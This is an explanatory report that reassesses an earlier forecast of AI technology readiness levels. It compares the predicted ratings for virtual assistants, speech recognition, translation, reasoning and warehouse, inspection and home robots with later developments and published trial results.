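Virtual assistants are the only technology for which the authors drew charts for different dates. There are three generality levels. The first is a chatbot that answers set questions in one field, such as ticket sales. The second takes spoken requests on many subjects, as Siri and Alexa do. The third can discuss anything at a professional level, learns the user's routines and acts before being asked. The history is mostly about the second level:

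| Date | TRL at level 2 | What existed |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 1–3 | Speech recognition on personal computers, and IBM's Simon phone of 1994, which had a calendar and email but worked through menus |
| 2010 | 3–7 | Google Voice Search, and prototypes of IBM's question-answering system Watson |
| 2020 | 7–9 | Siri (2011), Google Now, Cortana and Amazon Echo |

The authors argue that comparing whole curves from different years shows progress better than following one point over time, because people keep expecting more of a technology. For example, measuring smartphones only by ownership would show no progress once everybody had one, even though the phones kept gaining functions. Over the two decades, the steep drop in the curve for virtual assistants moved from just after the first level to just after the second.

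In the chart, level 2 takes twenty years to rise from TRL 1–3 to TRL 7–9. Level 3 was at TRL 1–3 in 2020, so at the same pace it would reach TRL 7–9 in about 2040. The authors also generally take a steep drop in readiness from one level to the next, like the one between levels 2 and 3, to mean that fundamental research is needed. But they wrote that level 3 might be changing rapidly, because companies were investing heavily and level 2 assistants were everywhere. They noted elsewhere that large technology companies can turn a new technique into a product within a year, as Google did when it added the language model BERT to its search engine.

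The faster forecast was right. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, six months after the second edition came out, and it could hold a conversation on almost any subject. In September 2025 OpenAI added a feature called Pulse for its highest-paying subscribers. Pulse does research overnight, based on the user's past chats and, if the user allows it, their calendar, and presents the results in the morning. ChatGPT, a commercial product, thus combines open-ended conversation, a model of the user and some anticipation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *We're living in an AI twilight zone*, call AI "underwhelming in daily use", although they find its trajectory terrifying. This is an impression from two columnists, and a TRL would not reflect it.

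### How the other forecasts turned out

The authors also forecast speech recognition well. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a transcription model trained on 680,000 hours of audio. The company reported that it came close to human accuracy and robustness in English, while accuracy in other languages varied widely with the amount of training data. The authors had expected more data to help with noise and accents in this way. Whisper does little to solve the problem they considered harder, understanding the speaker's intention.

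It is harder to say whether unrestricted translation is still a utopia. In November 2025 Amazon began to offer some self-published authors automatic translation of whole books, at first between English and Spanish and from German into English. Books were the reassessment's example of what machines could not translate. A product on sale would normally count as TRL 9, but only if the translations are of high quality, and the scale sets no threshold for quality. Someone who wants the rating to stay at 1 can always point to a mistranslation. TRL 1 is nonetheless too low for a capability that companies sell, even in an imperfect form.

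The 2022 reassessment predicted that a general apprentice, able to learn tasks by demonstration, would transform office work and programming, because people could automate a repetitive task by showing it once instead of writing a script. It did not foresee that coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, released in 2025, would achieve much of this from a description in words. The user explains the task, and the agent writes, runs and corrects the program. The forecast about learning from demonstrations may hold in its narrow sense, since these tools seldom learn by watching. But a funder who relied on it to judge how soon programmers' work would change would have been badly misled.

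The low rating for reasoning has become the most outdated. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

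The Riemann proof bears on the claim that models predict small steps and do not plan. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, starting in an easier setting and then moving to another where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end, so the planning was shared. No version exists that a person could read, and Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, as Romero notes in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics* (2026). Still, a system that supplies a decisive idea in a proof this difficult is far beyond TRL 1 to 3 at reasoning, at least in mathematics. The level also includes common sense about physics and other people, and the proof is not evidence of that.

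Mathematics may be a favourable case, because a program can check the answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like this and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, generality levels based on breadth of subject omit an important factor, which is whether developers have a reliable test to train against. They have one for proofs but not for literary translations, though both can be very hard.

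The JRC picked out the right technologies early. It grouped multi-modal models and generated media with the flat curves, which it considered promising, and said that assistants might advance quickly. But it also gave low ratings to abilities that those promising models soon acquired, and said that these abilities needed fundamental research. Both results arose because the JRC judged the new models by what they might become, and the older technologies by how slowly each had moved in the past. The low ratings matter more to a funder, who would have used the ratings one technology at a time.

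A technology that is ready for use may still take time to have an effect. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention a theory of "hyper-adoption", which holds that people take up new technology ever faster. Electricity, for example, took 70 years to reach most people, and the internet took 20. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues saw the same happening with voice assistants. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but think its effects will come only as fast as people and organisations change. The two views are partly compatible, because millions of people can start using a chatbot in a few months while their employers go on working as before. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years unless regulators and researchers find faster ways to test. A drug-discovery system could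 reach TRL 9 long before any patient received a drug that came from it.

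## Robots in warehouses, industrial inspection and the home

Unlike translators, chatbots and drug-discovery programs, which work only with data, robots must also handle physical objects. The JRC's ratings for three kinds of robot are lowest where the robot must grasp or repair objects of many shapes. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues added warehouse robots and inspection robots in 2022 and reprinted their 2020 entry on home cleaning robots.

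| Technology | What the robot must do | TRL in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | Carry goods on fixed routes in an adapted building | 9 |
| Warehouse | Move freely in ordinary buildings, possibly among people | 7–9 |
| Warehouse | Handle goods, including picking | 5–8 |
| Ground inspection | Inspect and repair under remote control | 9 |
| Ground inspection | Do the same with software that assists the operator | No number in the prose |
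| Ground inspection | Inspect autonomously | 7 |
| Ground inspection | Inspect and repair autonomously | 3 |
| Aerial inspection | Inspect without touching anything | 9 |
| Aerial inspection | Also do simple maintenance | 7 |
| Aerial inspection | Also do dexterous repairs | 2–3 |
| Home cleaning | One task, such as vacuuming | 9 |
| Home cleaning | One task with varied objects, such as folding laundry | 3 |
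| Home cleaning | General housework | 1 |

The Commission's 2022 reassessment says that a robot using AI should follow instructions without a person controlling it, either on site or remotely. It applies this standard inconsistently, because it gives ground inspection a TRL of 9 on the basis of remotely controlled robots. The meaning of a rating therefore depends on whether the evidence is a demonstration, a remotely controlled robot or a robot that works on its own.

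### Moving goods around a warehouse

Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva in 2012. A Kiva robot drives under a set of shelves, lifts it and carries it to a person, who takes out the item. Much of the robot's reliability comes from how the warehouse is set up. The robot uses codes on the floor to work out where it is, where other makers use laser reflectors or magnetic lines, and it works in an area separate from people. At this level, a robot that meets an obstacle stops until somebody removes the obstacle.

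At the second level, the robots map the building themselves and steer around obstacles, so the owner doesn't have to rebuild anything. Several companies sold such robots by 2022, which is why the range reaches TRL 9. The lower end covers less mature variants, such as drones that carry goods and robots that predict where people will walk, both at TRL 6 to 7. Amazon's Proteus robot now moves carts through areas it shares with staff. In June 2026 the company presented an upgraded mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

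Amazon deployed its millionth robot in 2025, when it had about 1.2 million warehouse workers, according to GeekWire. Comparing the two numbers is misleading because most of the robots only move things. In October 2026, only a few thousand were arms that pick up goods or packages, according to 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), a Chinese account of an Ars Technica interview with an Amazon robotics executive.

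### What the picking contests showed

The range of 5 to 8 for handling goods covers some easy cases. Pallets come in standard sizes, and Toru, a robot from the German company Magazino, picks small boxes from shelves with a suction gripper. *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025) still describes Toru as replacing human pickers only where the product range is restricted, and gives shoeboxes as the example.

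The reassessment's evidence on handling mixed goods came partly from contests that Amazon funded from 2015 to 2017. In the first contest, one team used twelve small wheeled robots to drag items out of the shelves and onto a conveyor belt, while others combined suction with mechanical fingers, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016). The winners of the 2016 contest studied the first contest's results and concluded that suction worked best. They also made their robot fast enough to try again after a failed grasp (Hernandez et al., *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016*, 2016).

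In the 2017 picking task, a robot had 15 minutes to take 10 specified items out of a container of 32 and put them into three boxes. Half of the items came from a set the teams had trained on, and the teams first saw the other half 45 minutes before their run. The winning robot succeeded in 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds per attempt, according to Park, Kulick and colleagues in *Vulcan Pick*.

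Real warehouses are harder than the contests. Hudson, Hooks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stow* that the contests involved tens of products, whereas an Amazon warehouse has more than a million, many of them new and with only approximate measurements on file. A working robot also has to pack the shelves tightly, leave every item within reach, and avoid breaking or dropping anything. The contests were therefore fair evidence for the lower part of the JRC's range, but not for the top.

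### Picking systems in service

Amazon has since published detailed results, which differ sharply between packages and loose goods. Its Robin arms lift parcels one at a time from a jumbled pile and place them on mobile robots for sorting. *Demonstrating large-scale package manipulation via learned metrics of pick success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes a model trained on more than 394,000 picks to predict which grasps would succeed. The system handled more than 200 million parcels during the evaluation, with a reported success rate of 98%, according to an analysis by BTW Media. This puts Robin at TRL 9.

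A newer system, Vulcan, handles loose goods, with one machine for filling shelves and another for emptying them. The shelves consist of crowded fabric compartments with elastic bands across the front. To put an item away, Vulcan first estimates from camera images how much room it could make in each compartment. One device hooks the bands aside. The main arm then slides a thin metal plank into the compartment, pushes the contents together, and feeds in the new item from small conveyor belts built into its gripper. Amazon's engineers chose several special-purpose devices over a general-purpose hand, so narrowing the task was part of the solution here too.

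Hudson and colleagues analysed 100,000 attempts by robots to put items away in a working warehouse, and 86% succeeded. The success rate was 91% when the robots only had to insert an item into free space or stack it, and 67% when they had to push other items aside first. In March 2025 the robots put away 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor, but a person still checked each item and loaded it into the system.

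Speed is thus less of a problem than mistakes. The robot dropped something in 3.8% of attempts and damaged something in 0.24%. Amazon's staff put away more than 14 billion items a year, and at that volume the damage rate would mean about 34 million damaged items.

Park and colleagues report that the robot that takes items off the shelves had a success rate above 90% over six months and more than 12,000 customer orders. Software had already screened the requests and sent those it classified as too hard to human pickers. Many of the remaining requests ended without an attempt because the robot couldn't find a safe way to reach the item. BTW Media calculates that in the last three months of the trial, the robot succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 91%, but completed only 71% of the 6,561 requests it received. A warehouse manager deciding how many people to keep on the shift needs the 71%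 figure, because the 91% measures only how well the robot grasps the items it attempts to pick.

Vulcan was at about TRL 7 in early 2025, a prototype doing real work. The picking machine ran for around six hours each weekday, although Amazon designed it to run around the clock. Hogg (2025) reported for Fortune that by May 2025 Amazon was using Vulcan in Spokane, Washington, testing it in Hamburg, and planning further sites for 2026. In October 2026 the company was planning wider use for 2027. Amazon may not be aiming to replace human pickers entirely. It presents Vulcan as a way to spare staff the top shelves, which they reach by stepladder, and the lowest ones. Hudson and colleagues estimate that giving robots only the top rows would make the human workers 4.5% faster.

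Launch announcements are much weaker evidence than these trials. In October 2025, Amazon presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robotic arms, in *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025). Four months later, the company added a note to the announcement saying it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations.

Under the JRC's best-performer rule, Robin alone raises the handling of goods to TRL 9. That rating would be misleading because it would apply equally to parcels and loose goods. The scale also wrongly treats handling as a more general form of moving around. A fixed arm that could pick every product Amazon sells would still fail the level below, which requires moving through a building.

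### Inspection and repair on the ground

Inspection robots work in places that are dangerous or unpleasant for people, such as sewers, storage tanks, mines and offshore platforms. Remotely controlled pipe robots have been on the market since the 1990s. They film the inside of a pipe for a person to assess, and some carry drills or water jets that the operator also controls. Magnetic crawlers inspect oil tanks by measuring the thickness of the metal with ultrasound. The TRL of 9 is well founded, but it mostly applies to machines with little AI.

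At the second level, software takes over part of the operator's work, for example by building a 3D model of the surroundings or warning of a drop. Neither the main text nor the chart's misplaced caption gives a technology readiness level (TRL) for this. If the levels are nested, as the method requires, the TRL must be at least 7, the rating for autonomous inspection.

The TRL 7 rating for autonomous inspection is doubtful. The report justifies it by saying that the main companies in the industry did not yet offer autonomous inspection, but its method is to rate the best performer, whoever that is. One of its examples for the second level, RedZone's Solo, inspects small sewers unattended and returns by itself, which seems to be autonomous inspection in a narrow setting. Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged robot Spot in 2020, and in early 2021 added a charging dock so that Spot could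 repeat inspection rounds with little or no human help. Autonomous inspection was therefore probably at TRL 9 before the 2022 edition appeared.

According to the 2022 reassessment, a buyer could already get the parts for an autonomous repair robot off the shelf, including mobile bases, arms and cameras, but researchers still lacked a reliable way to make them open a valve or cut a pipe in an unfamiliar place. Boston Dynamics sells an arm for its Spot robot that can open doors and turn valves, but an operator normally selects what to grasp on a screen, so it is a product at the assisted level and not evidence that robots can do repairs alone.

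### Inspection and repair from the air

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues gave flying robots a separate chart because the markets for flying and ground robots had matured at different speeds. Ground robots had been used under remote control for decades, while aerial inspection grew mainly in the 2010s, helped by a drone industry that already sold sturdy aircraft. Drones also suit different jobs, such as inspecting wind turbines, the undersides of bridges and other large structures above the ground.

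Separating ground and aerial robots makes sense, but the two charts use different scales. The ground chart treats remote control and autonomy as separate levels, while the first level of the aerial chart includes both, so a drone with a human pilot is enough for TRL 9. The ratings of 9 for aerial inspection and 7 for autonomous ground inspection therefore don't show that flying robots are more autonomous.

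Simple maintenance by drone involves touching a structure or applying something to it. The 2022 examples were a drone that presses an ultrasonic sensor against metal, another that cleans and de-ices turbine blades, and a third that inspects industrial plants by contact. All were prototypes that had worked in real settings, which put them at TRL 7. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues expected this level of maintenance to reach TRL 9 between 2025 and 2027, one of the few dated forecasts in the reassessment.

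The forecast has come true for the simplest jobs. In 2024 the Swiss company Flyability, which the 2022 reassessment listed under plain inspection, released an ultrasonic probe for its Elios 3 drone, and the American company Lucid Bots sells drones that wash buildings. People fly these drones, which the aerial scale allows. But Aerones, the company behind the blade-cleaning drone, now services turbine blades mainly with robots that it hoists up the tower on cables rather than with drones.

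Dexterous aerial repair remains at TRL 2 to 3 because of a problem that cables avoid. A robotic arm's weight shortens the drone's flight, and pushing the arm against a crack or a bolt also moves the drone. The reassessment also lists control, motion planning and perception as unsolved. It nevertheless classes the inspection charts as flat, which it treats as a sign of smooth progress, although readiness drops by four levels for ground robots and by at least four for aerial robots when they have to make real repairs.

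### Cleaning the home

The robot vacuum cleaner, the reassessment's standard example of a narrowed task, is a low disc that rolls across the floor. It needs to recognise walls, stairs and obstacles and plan a route around the room, but it never has to pick anything up. Robots that clean windows, clean pools or mow lawns also have bodies built for one job.

Folding laundry is also a single job, but every garment is different and changes shape when the robot touches it. The authors knew of prototypes for folding and ironing, but bed-making had not reached that stage. They settled on TRL 3. They found no evidence that robots that do many chores were above TRL 1.

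The Commission's 2022 reassessment argues that only a general robot, able to do many different chores, would transform homes. A household that automated its chores one by one would end up with dozens of gadgets to store, maintain and eventually throw away. A general robot could replace some of the machines people already own, perhaps even the dishwasher, and this would matter most in a small flat.

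It is less clear how the industry will get from robot vacuum cleaners to robots that do harder tasks. The reassessment cites the vacuum cleaner as an intermediate product that can pay for work on those tasks, but its own entry on home robots reports that manufacturers were competing by adding video calls and voice assistants instead. No large manufacturer offered the next step until 2025, when the Chinese company Roborock began selling the Saros Z70, a vacuum cleaner with a folding arm that picks up socks and other objects of up to 300 grams. As a product on sale, it is well past TRL 3, but it handles a much smaller set of objects than that level describes.

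Research on general housework has also moved beyond TRL 1. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. The robots were controlled by π0.5, one of a family of models that extend the multi-modal models of the previous section from words and pictures to movements. This was an experiment in real homes, so TRL 4 or 5 is a reasonable estimate.

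*ZERITH V2.5* (2026) compares three such models on real robots and gives an idea of what is still missing. The best model moved objects from one place to another in 97 of 100 trials, but fitted a bag into a waste bin in only 8 of 20. π0.5 succeeded in 95 of 100 and 7 of 20. The difference between 8 and 7 is too small to be meaningful with 20 trials, but the gap between the two tasks is large for every model. A plastic bag is soft and has to end up open and hooked over a rim, and much housework involves other soft items, such as sheets, clothes and cloths.

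NEO, a humanoid robot for household chores, drew more attention in 2025 than any other home robot, and it is the hardest to rate. The company 1X opened orders in October of that year at $20,000, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. When NEO can't do a chore on its own, a 1X employee can steer it remotely with the owner's permission. In a demonstration for the Wall Street Journal before the launch, a human operator controlled everything the robot did.

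A remotely operated NEO in daily use would be at TRL 9 on a scale like the one for ground inspection, but that rating would be little evidence of how ready robots are to do housework autonomously. A person would still be doing the cleaning, using a camera inside the owner's home. Rating NEO as an autonomous robot would require knowing what share of chores it finishes without an operator, the household equivalent of the 71% for Vulcan.
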